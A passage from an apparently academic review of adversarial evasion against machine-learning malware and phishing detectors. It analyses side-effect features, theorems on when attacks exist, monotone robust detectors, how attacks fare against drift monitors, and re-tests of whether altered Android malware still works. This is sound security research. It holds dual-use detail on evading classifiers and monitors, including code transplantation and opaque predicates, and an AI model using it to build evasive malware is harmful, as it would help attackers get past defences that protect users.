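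Pages with three of the four kinds of laboratory change deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages. The exception was added typos, which people noticed significantly more often. They tended to overlook a replaced background, even though it is a much larger visual change. A limit on the size of a change is therefore a poor substitute for testing the change on people. All participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

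The criminals' own pages were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues also cite a security company whose detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month, some with alterations most people would notice. Real attackers evidently use implausible pages, as one would expect from the fourth position, though this probably loses them some victims.

The fourth position can accommodate phishing without restoring Π. A page that persuades nobody to enter a password doesn't work, so a test with human subjects belongs in Υ with the other tests of function. The same goes for an Android app that a victim has to choose to install. It has to look acceptable on the victim's screen, but its code doesn't have to look natural to an analyst. Scano and colleagues describe plausibility as looking inconspicuous to both users and analysts, but their argument is much stronger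 for analysts than for users.

### Drift monitors as a further check

Malware changes over time, so some defenders run a drift monitor to find files unlike those in the classifier's training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) models a defender who sends the k most unusual files to an analyst. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file harmless and the monitor does not select it. In most of the paper's experiments, k is 500, which is about 8% of the month's files in the Windows data and 12% in the Android data.

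Larger changes made the attack more successful against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, success rose from about 78% to 100% when the limit on changes to each modifiable feature was raised from one quarter to three quarters of its range. When the defender added a monitor called CADE, making large changes even larger could reduce overall success. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, and the extreme feature values put the altered files far from both centres.

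Another monitor, Transcendent, measures distance from a decision boundary, so a file far on the harmless side counts as typical, however strange it is in other ways. Large changes designed to fool a classifier lost effectiveness fastest against CADE but could be the better choice against Transcendent. How the extra check constrains the attacker therefore depends on which monitor the defender uses.

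Yang and colleagues assume that the analyst recognises and blocks any malware the monitor selects, so in their model an attacker must avoid selection and gains nothing by looking plausible to the analyst. This supports the fourth position's view that attackers need not fool analysts, provided that "evade" means evading the whole automated system and not just the classifier.

An attacker may also try to keep the drift signal small. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) add a penalty for distance from the original malware and measure how far the classifier's scores shift. Their penalty on Euclidean distance reduced one measure of this shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, from 0.0183 to 0.0121.

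That statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the malware's scores before and after the attack. The share of malware that scores below 50%, which the classifier calls harmless, is one point on those curves, so a statistic of 0.0121 means that the attack raised this share by at most 1.2 percentage points. The attack was hard to notice at this setting largely because it helped very little malware evade detection. Acharya and Zhang found that larger budgets increased both evasion and drift. Like Yang and colleagues, they altered only feature vectors, so neither study shows that real files could achieve these results.

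### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that security companies could supply. For example, they could report which preprocessing steps run before their classifiers, then rescan known evasive samples with and without each step. If a step is common and defeats most of the samples, it belongs in Λ for any attack on that kind of system. If hardly anyone runs it, requiring attacks to withstand it makes deployed detectors look safer than they are.

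Plausibility needs blind tests with working analysts who have their usual tools and time limits. As in the phishing study, the tests should compare altered malware with unaltered malware, to measure how much the alterations change an analyst's chance of catching it. An analyst who already recognises the original by its payload will probably recognise the altered version too, however plausible the additions are. The tests also need to be larger than the source-code study, which collected 90 judgements, because reliably telling a 60% success rate from guessing takes nearly 200 independent judgements.

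## Can unintended feature changes be predicted, and when must an attack exist?

In the toy bot detector so far, each move changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Few real edits are that tidy. Suppose the detector also measures how often an account posts, and that this posting rate p counts against the account with a weight of 1:

s = 4 + 2l − a − 2r + p

A new account has p = 0 and still scores 6. But people reply only to accounts that post, so each reply the owner gets also raises p by one step.

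The shortest attack used to take four steps, two of age and two replies. Those steps now bring p to 2 and the score to 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 + 2 = 2, so the detector flags the account. A reply now lowers the score by only 1 overall, the same as a step of age. Lowering the score from 6 to 0 therefore takes six steps, for example four of age and two replies.

### Side-effect features

Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features. Suppose the attacker starts from the vector x, chooses a perturbation δ* in feature space and then performs the transformations T on the real artifact. The side-effect vector is the difference between the result and the plan:

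η = φ(T(z)) − (x + δ*)

With the features in the order (a, r, l, p), the bot starts at (0, 0, 1, 0) and the planned change is δ* = (2, 2, 0, 0). The account ends up at (2, 2, 1, 2), so the side effects are η = (0, 0, 0, 2). For a linear classifier, they change the score by w·η, which is 2 here.

An attacker who adds an API call to a program also has to supply valid parameters and import the call's dependencies, and any of these may register as a feature. A tool that merges two programs may also have to rename duplicates and add class declarations. The same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

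Side effects follow no particular gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker. If frequent posting counted in an account's favour, with a weight of −1, each reply would lower the score by 3 and two replies would be enough.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare the side effects, η, of eleven attacks. They list η as zero for attacks on images, audio and text, and for one that appends bytes to Windows programs. They list it as roughly zero for an attack on PDFs and for the source-code attack by Quiring and colleagues, though the source-code value is debatable because moving a single declaration can change many features. The three attacks with clearly non-zero side effects, two on Android and one on JavaScript, all transplant code.

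### The analogy with projection

Pierazzi and colleagues describe side effects as a projection, like the one a numerical optimiser can use to move a point that has left the allowed search region back inside, normally to the nearest point. The attacker computes an ideal vector x + δ*, finds that no valid artifact has it, and ends up at x + δ* + η, which a valid artifact does have. In their drawing, the valid region consists of two separate pieces inside the region that Ω allows.

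The analogy explains where η comes from, but the attacker has no formula for the nearest valid point and ends up at whatever point the transformations produce. The bot's owner aims for (2, 2, 1, 0), which no account can have, and the planned moves produce (2, 2, 1, 2), which is 2 away. The nearest vector that a real account can have is (2, 1, 1, 1), about 1.4 away. That account scores 3, which is worse for the owner than the 2 from the planned moves, so smaller side effects don't necessarily make a better attack.

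If the attacker has pushed the score as low as Ω allows, side effects can only raise it, which makes the evasion less confident. If p can stay at zero, the lowest score in feature space is −3, at (5, 2, 1, 0). The best real account is (5, 2, 1, 2), which scores −1. Provided Ω includes every valid change, the real optimum can never be lower than the one in feature space, because it is a minimum over a subset of the same vectors. If an attack stops just past the decision boundary, its side effects may move the score back across the boundary or further past it.

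An attacker who can't predict η exactly may still be able to bound its effect. If the owner knows that replies can add at most 2 to the score through the posting rate, any plan that scores −2 or less before this effect is counted will produce an account that scores 0 or less. The plan (4, 2, 1, 0) scores exactly −2, and the account it produces scores 0.

### A condition every attack must meet

Before searching for a real artifact, an attacker or defender can check whether the feature-space problem has a solution. Theorem 1 of Pierazzi and colleagues states that a valid attack on z exists only if

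f_t(x + δ) < 0 for some δ ⊨ Ω

They prove this by contradiction, but a direct proof is shorter. Suppose the transformation sequence T is valid and evades the classifier. Let δ† = φ(T(z)) − x be the total change it makes to the features, including side effects. Since Γ determines Ω, every valid transformation changes the features in a way that satisfies Ω, so δ† ⊨ Ω. Since T evades the classifier, f_t(x + δ†) = f_t(φ(T(z))) < 0. Therefore δ† solves the feature-space problem.

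The theorem is most useful for ruling attacks out. If the link is fixed and the owner has no time to wait, the bot's score can't fall below 2, even if the posting rate stays at zero. The owner therefore knows, without testing any accounts, that none will evade the detector.

The proof holds only if Ω contains every change that a valid transformation can cause. The framework guarantees this by deriving Ω from Γ, but in practice researchers often write Ω by hand. As *PAD* (2023) notes, earlier malware studies used a "box" constraint, which keeps each feature between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are too tight, the theorem does not apply, and a real attack may exist even though the feature-space problem has no solution.

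Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, describe features that can fall even when an attacker only adds content to a program. EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows malware, includes histograms of the bytes in a program's readable strings. These histograms record proportions, so adding strings can raise some values and lower others. Because attackers can add strings easily but find it hard to remove them, a designer might wrongly assume that the features can only rise, which would be true if they were counts.

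Suppose one character makes up 100 of a program's 1,000 bytes, and the detector flags any program in which that character's share exceeds 8%. An attacker can add 1,000 bytes of other characters, which lowers the share from 10% to 5% without removing anything. Under the designer's rule, the share can't drop below 10%, so no attack would appear to exist.

Rules about function can fail in the same way. For example, fixing l at 1 excludes the account that works by showing the site's address in its profile picture.

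### A condition that guarantees an attack

Theorem 2 adds a second requirement, which is that the attacker can produce every permitted vector exactly:

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

If this requirement holds and the feature-space problem has a solution δ*, a valid attack exists. The requirement guarantees a valid T with φ(T(z)) = x + δ*, so f_t(φ(T(z))) < 0. Digital images come close to meeting the requirement because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

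The proof applies the requirement only to the vector that evades. Pierazzi and colleagues impose it on every vector because an attacker may never discover the transformation that yields a particular one. The theorem therefore accounts for the attacker's knowledge as well as which transformations exist.

Their proof also restates the requirement as the power to change any single feature by any amount while leaving the others alone. That version is stricter when features depend on each other. For example, if one feature marks TCP traffic and another marks UDP, switching protocols changes both. An attacker can't change either feature alone, but may still be able to produce every permitted combination.

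If the requirement holds for only some of the features, the attacker can restrict the search to them, since every solution found there corresponds to a real artifact (Corollary 2.1). For the toy bot, age is the only such feature. Waiting changes only the age, whereas replies and posting rate rise together and the link has to stay.

Changing age alone lowers the score from 6 to only 1, because age can't exceed 5. Yet the account with a = 4 and r = 2 evades with a score of 0, and waiting one more step lowers its score to −1. The sufficient condition is therefore not necessary. An attacker who follows the corollary and finds no attack may have missed one that depends on features with side effects.

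Theorem 1 requires an Ω that leaves out nothing the attacker can do, and Theorem 2 requires one that includes nothing the attacker can't do. Only the exact set of possible changes meets both requirements, and for that set an attack exists if and only if the feature-space problem has a solution. For the toy bot we can compare the exact set with one that is too small and one that is too large:

| Changes that Ω allows | Lowest-scoring vector (a, r, l, p) | Score | Conclusion |
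|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | (5, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | None, because an attack may need other changes |
| Age and replies, with p rising by one per reply | (5, 2, 1, 2) | −1 | An attack exists |
| Age, replies and p, each free to rise separately | (5, 2, 1, 0) | −3 | None, because no real account may have this vector |

A defender who doesn't know the exact set can still test the other two. A score of 0 or less in the top row would have proved that an attack exists, and a score above 0 in the bottom row would have proved that none does. Neither happened here, so the defender can't tell from these two rows whether an attack exists. A box constraint can't describe the middle row, because any box that contains both the starting vector (0, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1, 2) also contains (5, 2, 1, 0), which is impossible.

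### When no attack can exist

Gimenez and colleagues identify a class of detectors that an attacker can't evade with a given set of transformations M. They write P ≤_M P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ using M. Suppose that no transformation in M ever lowers a feature, and that the classifier is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. Then P ≤_M P′ implies that

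φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature, and so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′))

A program that the detector flags therefore stays flagged no matter how many transformations the attacker applies. The defender needs to know only that no side effect lowers a feature's value, not how large the side effects are.

It is hard to find features of this kind that still separate malware from ordinary programs. A toy detector that used only the link would be impossible to evade without deleting the link, but it would also flag everyone who shares the site. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand, compared with several thousand in EMBER. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier monotone detector for Windows malware had many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

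The guarantee also doesn't cover transformations outside M or attacks that start from a harmless program. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest investigating whether an app with only a few malicious pieces could evade a monotone detector.

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. Their proof assumes that transformations never lower a robust detector's score, but their definition of robustness requires only that a flagged program stay above the threshold. The proof is easy to fix by using the detector's verdict as the processed feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, because no transformation can change a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0. But the converse then does little more than restate the definition of "robust", and it doesn't help in finding a good detector.

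### Listing side effects in a matrix

In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues judged it "generally infeasible or impossible" to compute in advance exactly how side effects would change the attack objective. They argued that nobody can write the problem-space constraints Γ as a formula. They limited this claim to domains such as software, where an artifact looks very different from its feature vector and the feature mapping is neither invertible nor differentiable.

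Scano and colleagues disagree, at least for some detectors. Their encoding matrix E has a row for each feature and a column for each transformation. An entry is 1 if the transformation adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. With t as the list of transformations the attacker applies, the new vector is

x′ = x + Π_X(Et)

The projection Π_X keeps feature values within their permitted range and is unrelated to the plausibility tests Π. If two transformations add the same binary feature, Et contains a 2, which the projection reduces to 1. As written, the formula projects Et before adding x, which would turn every −1 in Et into 0 when the permitted values are 0 and 1. The method works as described if the projection applies to the sum, so that x′ = Π_X(x + Et).

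A side effect is then simply an extra non-zero entry in a column. For the toy bot, waiting has the column (1, 0, 0, 0) and obtaining a reply has the column (0, 1, 0, 1). The weights are w = (−1, −2, 2, 1), so

wᵀE = (−1, −1)

Each move lowers the score by 1, so the attack takes six steps. To work this out, the attacker needed to know only the effect of each available move, not a formula for Γ. This weakens the 2020 argument, because an attacker can know what particular edits do without a description of all valid artifacts.

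Scano and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear detector that has three features. The app starts at (0, 1, 0) and the attacker may apply one transformation. Hiding feature 2 looks best because of its large weight, but it also adds feature 3, which cancels the gain. The other transformation lowers the score by 0.5. Weights of −0.5, 1 and 1 would fit this description, if the other transformation adds feature 1:

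wᵀE = (−0.5, −1 + 1) = (−0.5, 0)

An attacker who ignored side effects would choose the useless transformation, while the matrix points to the useful one.

For a linear detector, Scano and colleagues select the λ transformations with the largest absolute entries in wᵀE. An attacker would want the most negative entries, since a large positive one raises the score. Even that choice is guaranteed to be optimal only if the transformations don't overlap. If two transformations add the same feature, which has weight −1, their entries in wᵀE add up to a drop of 2 in the score, but clipping limits the drop to 1.

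### Estimated and actual side effects

The Android attack in the 2020 paper already used something close to an encoding matrix. For each of the 500 features that counted most strongly in an app's favour, its program took up to five pieces of harmless code, injected each into a nearly empty app, and recorded which features appeared. It discarded any piece that looked malicious on balance. The search then combined the remaining records with the malware's own features using a logical OR, which for binary features is the same as adding a column of E and clipping at 1.

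McFadden and colleagues still describe transplantation this way in 2026, with each code fragment carrying "known features". To test how complete that knowledge is, Scano and colleagues fixed a fault that had stopped most of the altered apps from building, ran the 2020 attack on 100 malicious apps, and compared the estimated feature changes with the actual ones.

| Average number of features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
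|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, estimated beforehand | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Transplantation, actual | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| Scano and colleagues' smaller edits, actual | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The actual number was about four times the estimate for Drebin and twice the estimate for Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues attribute the difference to FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool the attack uses, which adds further features when it imports the classes that the transplanted code depends on. Injecting each piece of code into a nearly empty app should have revealed at least some of these features, but Scano and colleagues say the estimates cover only the features in the transplanted code itself.

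Scano and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly estimate these imports in advance, so they agree with the 2020 claim for transplantation. They disagree with it for smaller edits, which needed no more feature changes than an idealised attack on the feature vectors alone. Drebin's features are the same in both cases, so the difficulty of predicting side effects here comes from the method of editing.

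Despite poor estimates, the transplantation attack, once repaired, got past both detectors every time, though with far more changes than necessary. The shortfall was similar for the two detectors, averaging 15.7 and 13.3 features, even though the attack on Sec-SVM planned many more changes. This would make sense if different pieces of code import much of the same material, but two averages are weak evidence for that.

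The number of side effects also depends on what the detector measures. Transplantation altered an average of 913.5 components per app, compared with 8.6 for the smaller edits. Only a small part of these changes appears in the table, partly because the experiment used only 10,000 selected Drebin features. A detector that measured more of each app would probably record more side effects from the same edit.

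An attacker can also build the altered artifact and measure its features instead of predicting them. Pierazzi and colleagues' 2020 attack does this once, at the end, to check that the finished app evades. Scano and colleagues' black-box attack submits real altered apps throughout, so each score it receives includes the side effects. Prediction mainly saves time. In the 2020 attack, modifying an app usually took up to 100 seconds, while the search through feature vectors took almost none.

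### Which features allow a matrix

A fixed matrix works if each transformation has the same effect on the features whatever else the attacker does. Whether this holds depends largely on the kind of feature:

| Kind of feature | Effect of an edit | Does a fixed column work? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a named item, such as a permission | Adding the item gives 1, even if it was there already | Yes, with clipping |
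| Count of items | Additions and removals sum | Yes |
| Presence of an item that occurs several times | Hiding one occurrence changes nothing, and hiding all of them gives 0 | Only if one column hides them all |
| Share or average | Depends on the size and content of the whole file | No, but a formula may work |
| Sequence of neighbouring items | Depends on what comes before and after | No |
| Behaviour recorded while the program runs | Can vary between runs of the same file | No |

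Drebin's features record which strings are present, so Scano and colleagues could fill in its matrix by matching strings. For items that occur several times, they combined up to five occurrences into a single transformation and discarded cases that needed more. When they can't determine the matrix exactly, they start from an approximation. If unexpected side effects appear, they apply transformations one at a time and keep only those that improve the result.

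The white-box experiments, which use the matrix, cover only Drebin and Sec-SVM, and these two detectors share the same features. Two other detectors, MaMaDroid and APIGraph, appear only in the black-box experiments, so those results don't show that a matrix would work for them.

Changes in counts are equally easy to predict. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of replacing a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to its equivalent, CreateFileEx. In any program, this lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. A defender who knows this can use the sum of the two counts as a feature. The swap leaves the sum unchanged, so it can't help malware evade a monotone classifier that uses the sum.

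Their training method, ERDALT, generalises this by learning combinations of features that none of the attacker's known changes can lower. It assumes that a transformation's effect doesn't depend on the program, but their formal condition is weaker and requires only that the set of possible changes be finite. With binary features, the set is always finite, even if the same edit affects every program differently.

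The assumption fails for features that are shares. In the earlier example, adding 1,000 bytes lowers the character's share from 10% to 5%, but adding another 1,000 lowers it only to 3.3%, so no fixed number describes both changes. The attacker can still predict the result by tracking the underlying counts and dividing at the end. Side effects can therefore be predictable even when a matrix can't represent them.

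Edits can interact when features describe sequences. Suppose the features are pairs of neighbouring instructions and a program contains A followed by B. Inserting X between them replaces the pair AB with AX and XB, while inserting Y instead gives AY and YB. Inserting X and then Y gives AX, XY and YB. Adding the two columns of feature changes gives the wrong result because it omits XY and includes XB and AY. An attacker can compute the correct result by applying both edits and extracting the features again, but has to do so for each combination and position.

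Network traffic has similar links between features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) attributes side effects to correlations and constraints that an attacker must respect when turning a feature vector back into packets. Some of these follow from arithmetic, such as the effect of an extra packet on average packet size. Others depend on how a remote computer responds.

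Feature changes are harder still to predict for detectors that watch a program run, because the same file may produce different feature vectors on different runs. An attacker can at best estimate how likely each feature is to change. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks such detectors and runs every sample five times before the attack and five times after each version of the attack. The more kinds of API call the attack can choose from, the more this variation affects its results. The paper also notes that a solution computed in feature space may include calls that the original malware doesn't import.

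### Can any algorithm guarantee an evasion?

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) considers the existence of attacks from the perspective of a defender who wants evasive malware as training data. Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious program m that keep its function, and let D be a detector that labels files 1 for malware and 0 for harmless. An attack must find a variant m′ in V(m) with D(m′) = 0.

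Rullo observes that there may be no evasive variant, in which case every algorithm fails. Even if one exists, a search may need arbitrarily many iterations to find it, so no single limit on iterations is enough for every malware sample, detector and algorithm. Rullo concludes that no algorithm can guarantee even one evasion for every pair of detector and malware sample.

The conclusion is correct, but a detector that flags every file is enough to prove it. No variant evades that detector, but nobody would use it because it also flags every harmless program. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect attacks to fail against a detector that people would deploy. Monotone detectors are more informative examples because they can distinguish some malware from harmless software and still stop every attack limited to M. But they don't establish Rullo's stronger claim, because V(m) contains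 every working variant, including those that M can't produce.

Rullo's statement that no single limit on iterations covers every case is weaker than it sounds. If V(m) is finite and the attacker can list its members, checking them one by one either finds an evading variant or proves that none exists. This is compatible with Rullo's statement because the number of checks depends on the malware. If V(m) is infinite but the attacker can still list its members, the search will eventually reach an evading variant if one exists, but it can never confirm that none does.

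The toy bot has six possible ages and three possible reply counts, so an owner who keeps the link can check all 18 accounts. An owner who can wait at most two steps has only nine to check. The lowest score among them is 2, which proves that waiting and replies can't produce an evasion in time.

Real sets of variants are far too large for this. In one of Scano and colleagues' experiments, each app had an average of about 3,080 possible changes, and the attack could apply up to 300 of them together, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

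Rullo's practical complaint is that the number of evasive variants varies greatly between malware samples and may be zero, so defenders can't rely on them for a steady supply of training data. That may well be true, but it depends on success rates, which the proof can't establish. The paper instead proposes generating feature vectors inside the detector by moving those of harmless files towards the malware. Defenders can always generate as many of these vectors as they want because the vectors don't have to correspond to actual programs.

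Scano and colleagues' black-box attack on APIGraph found no evasion for 15 of 100 apps in one dataset within its limit of 40 queries. Those apps may have had no evading variant, or the search may have stopped too early. Showing that none existed would have required an exhaustive search or a feature-space problem with no solution, under an Ω broad enough to include every change the attacker could make.

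## How is preserved behaviour established?

All four positions require malware to keep working after an attack alters it. An attacker can try to show that it still works by arguing that the changes can't affect its behaviour, or by running the altered program and watching what it does. The two methods gave very different results for one well-known Android attack.

### By construction or by test

An argument by construction shows that no single transformation changes behaviour, so no sequence of them does either. This covers all inputs, including those a tester would not think to try. But it applies only to the transformations as designed, so even if the argument is sound, a bug in the software that carries them out can still crash the app.

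A test examines the actual file, bugs included, but only on the inputs the tester tries and for as long as the test runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks, seven of them on programs or documents. Four of these seven rely on the way the changes are constructed to preserve behaviour, and the other three rely on tests. For example, the argument for appending bytes to a Windows program is that the malicious code itself stays the same. The tests range from comparing a program's API calls and return values to installing an app and starting it.

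A stricter test suite Υ can lower the success rate of the same attack against the same detector, because fewer altered apps count as valid.

### The 2020 Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They trained the detectors on a random two thirds of the apps and attacked malware from the remaining third. They didn't split the apps by date because malware changes over time, and a detector's failure to recognize newer malware could have been mistaken for the attack's success.

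Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test portion, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM, its hardened variant, detected 4,108. The attack started only from the detected apps, since the others already evaded the detector. A low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the app crossed the decision boundary, while a high-confidence attack continued until the app scored well within the range of ordinary apps.

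| Detector | Attack | Apps altered without tool errors | Evaded, among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | High confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues left out the tool errors because they attributed them to bugs in FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool, rather than a limit of the method. If we count these errors as failed attacks, the success rate ranges from 73.3% to 89.5%.

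The argument that the malware kept its behaviour is based on how the attack was built. The attack only adds code, and opaque predicates, which are conditions that are almost certain to be false, keep that code from running. None of these conditions came out true in 100 million random trials, so the chance of a true result is at most about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence.

They also installed the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and started them. They called this a smoke test, a quick check for gross damage, and acknowledged that it could not explore every path through an app. In their comparison of attacks, they list this check under plausibility, and under preserved semantics they cite only the construction.

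### Levels of testing

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and compared how thoroughly each had tested its altered apps:

| Level | What the tester checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | The altered parts form a complete app | The phone may refuse to install it |
| Installation | The phone accepts the app | It may crash when it starts |
| Launch | The app starts | It may crash later |
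| Execution logs | The log shows no fatal error, or shows an expected message | The malicious function may have stopped without an error |
| Execution traces | The app makes the same important function calls as the original | The calls may have different inputs or results |

Testing of preserved behaviour stopped at rebuilding for two of the ten attacks and went as far as execution logs for four. None of the tests compared execution traces, and none had published code.

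Some researchers compare behaviour logs from the original and altered programs. *DMLDroid* (2025), which presents an Android detector, does this by running each altered app on an emulator with random input. The comparison can reveal a lost function even if nothing crashes. But random input reaches only part of an app, and Scano and colleagues note that malware often works in the background without leaving anything in the log.

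Their own test uses a physical phone, since some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator. A program explores the screens of the original and altered apps in the same systematic order for four minutes each. Meanwhile, a monitoring tool records calls to a chosen set of functions relevant to security, such as those for networking and data storage. If S(z) is the set of monitored functions the original calls and S(z′) the set the altered app calls, the altered app passes if

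S(z) ⊆ S(z′)

and its log shows neither a fatal error nor any sign that calls the attack inserted have run.

### The 2026 re-test

Scano and colleagues applied the published code of the 2020 attack to 100 malicious apps, after contacting its authors and trying several configurations. The code built four altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. They then repaired the code twice and tested the results after each repair. They also tested two other published attacks and their own. Because running apps takes time, they usually put 100 altered apps through the smoke test and 50 through the deeper tests.

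| Attack | Passed smoke test | Ran without fatal errors | Matched the original's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues' attack | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

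The smoke test gave the 2020 attack a perfect score both when all the sampled apps crashed and when all of them ran.

For the trace results of the twice-repaired attack, the paper's table lists 32 matches out of 50, but the text gives 38, so the rate is either 64% or 76%. Sampling error is about as large as this discrepancy, since 32 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 76%.

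Pierazzi and colleagues may still have been right to report that their apps started. The re-test used Android 11, which Google released after the 2020 paper appeared, and an older version may have accepted code that Android 11 rejected. But the results show that the original check is weak evidence that the apps work on another system.

ADE's results are harder to compare with the others. Its code produced no working builds from the apps in the re-test, so Scano and colleagues instead tested altered apps that ADE's authors had released.

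### Success adjusted for function

Within 40 queries, AdvDroidZero got 84% of its apps past Drebin on one of the two datasets, and Scano and colleagues' attack managed 94%. They estimate how many of these apps were also usable by multiplying each success rate by the attack's functional rate, the share of tested apps that passed the trace comparison:

AdvDroidZero: 0.84 × 0.56 ≈ 0.47

Their own attack: 0.94 × 0.92 ≈ 0.86

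(Their table gives 48% for AdvDroidZero, a small discrepancy.) The adjustment widens the gap between the attacks from 10 percentage points to 39.

The attacker needs an app that both evades and works:

P(evades and works) = P(evades) × P(works, given that it evades)

Multiplying by the overall functional rate assumes that apps that evade are as likely to work as apps that don't. Larger changes might make an app both more likely to evade and more likely to break, in which case the estimate would be too high. Without the assumption, success rates of 84% and 56% mean only that between 40% and 56% of AdvDroidZero's apps both evade and work. The range for Scano and colleagues' attack is 86% to 92%, so it still does better.

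They also use one average functional rate for every detector and both datasets. AdvDroidZero changed an average of 3,817 components per app on one dataset and 9,317 on the other, so the apps it modified may well break more often on the second.

The adjusted figure may still overstate AdvDroidZero's success rate. Only 66 of its 100 apps passed the smoke test, yet 42 of the 50 apps in the deeper tests ran without fatal errors. That would be very unlikely if the 50 were a random sample of all 100, so they probably came from the 66 that had already passed. The functional rate would then be 0.66 × 0.56, or about 37%, and the 84% success rate would fall to about 31%.

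Every app altered by the repaired 2020 attack evaded, so the share that both evaded and worked equals the functional rate, 64% or 76%. This calculation does not require assuming that evading and working are independent.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), a paper on defending Windows malware detectors, appears to apply this kind of adjustment twice, which makes the defence look better than it is. It reports an attack success rate of 29.3% and a pass rate of 92.4% on its validity checks. It lists their product, about 27%, as the success rate with function preserved. It then gives an "overall success" of 24.9%, the figure we get by multiplying by 92.4% again.

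The 92.4% is also the average of four pass rates, the lowest of which is 87.3%. If all four checks covered the same files, at most 87.3% of them passed every check. The checks examine the structure of the file, so passing them doesn't show that the program still does its job.

### What a trace comparison misses

Scano and colleagues' test checks whether each monitored function appears in the trace, but not how often the app calls it, in what order or with what inputs. An app that sends stolen data to a garbled address may call the same networking functions as one that sends it to the right address. The comparison also works in only one direction, so an altered app that makes extra monitored calls can pass unless the separate check on inserted calls catches them. The first position's definition of preserved semantics is stricter because it requires equal behaviour on every test.

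Four minutes may also be too short. If the toy bot posts its link once a day, a tester who watches for four minutes will probably see no post from either the original or an altered account that can no longer post. Similarly, if the original malware waits for a command and makes no monitored calls, S(z) is empty, and any altered version that doesn't crash will pass.

In other cases, the test is stricter than the attacker needs. Malware that still steals messages may fail because it no longer contacts an advertising server. The functional rate is the share of apps that kept all of the monitored behaviour, and the share with a working malicious function could be higher or lower.

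Random variation between runs can cause false failures too. If an app calls 50 monitored functions and each has a 99% chance of reappearing in a second run, an unaltered copy will match the first trace only about 61% of the time. Scano and colleagues explore apps systematically to reduce this variation, but they don't report how often an original app matches itself.

Their own attack passed 46 of 50 comparisons, so random variation probably causes few failures for apps like these. The table reports 18 failures for the repaired 2020 attack, a number that random variation couldn't easily explain. The text instead reports 12, and the difference between that and their own attack's four would be close to what chance could produce.

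### Tool faults and flawed ideas

The 2020 apps crashed in the re-test because of software faults. After the second repair, all 50 ran without fatal errors, although the underlying method had not changed. ADE's problems also seem to come mainly from poor implementation, since Scano and colleagues make many of the same kinds of change and far more of their apps keep working.

The 2020 attack's remaining trace failures are harder to explain. Scano and colleagues suggest that the added code never runs, but the app still checks the conditions that guard it, and these checks may prevent some of the original calls. If so, the argument by construction was incomplete because it covered the added code but not the effects of the guards. But checking a condition that is always false should take little time. The delay may have pushed some calls past the four-minute limit, or the tools may have damaged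 the apps without making them crash.

Testers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the original app with a copy rebuilt without changes, a copy with only the guards added, and the fully altered app. If the unchanged rebuild also fails, the cause is the tools or random variation. If failures first appear in the copy with only the guards, the construction needs to be re-examined.

Scano and colleagues used the first of these comparisons for two of their attack's four failures and found that both apps also broke when unpacked and rebuilt without changes. They blame the other two failures on the monitoring tool, which could not reconstruct the full trace. They still count all four against their attack, which is fair because they also count tool faults against the other attacks.

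Whether tool faults should count depends on the claim. In the re-test, more than half of the repaired attack's sampled apps passed the strictest test, which supports the claim that transplanting code can produce working, evasive malware. The published 2020 code produced no such apps, so the re-test does not support the claim that it can produce them in large numbers, at least on the system used.

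Pierazzi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and the journal version by Cortellazzi and colleagues came out before the re-test. No one seems to have repeated the re-test independently. An independent repeat would be useful because the same team designed both the test and the attack that did best on it. Scano and colleagues list the code for both as public. Running 50 pairs of apps for four minutes per app takes less than seven hours on one phone, but testing all of the roughly 4,770 apps from the 2020 low-confidence attack on Drebin the same way would take almost four weeks.

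## Does training against a feature-space model protect against real files?

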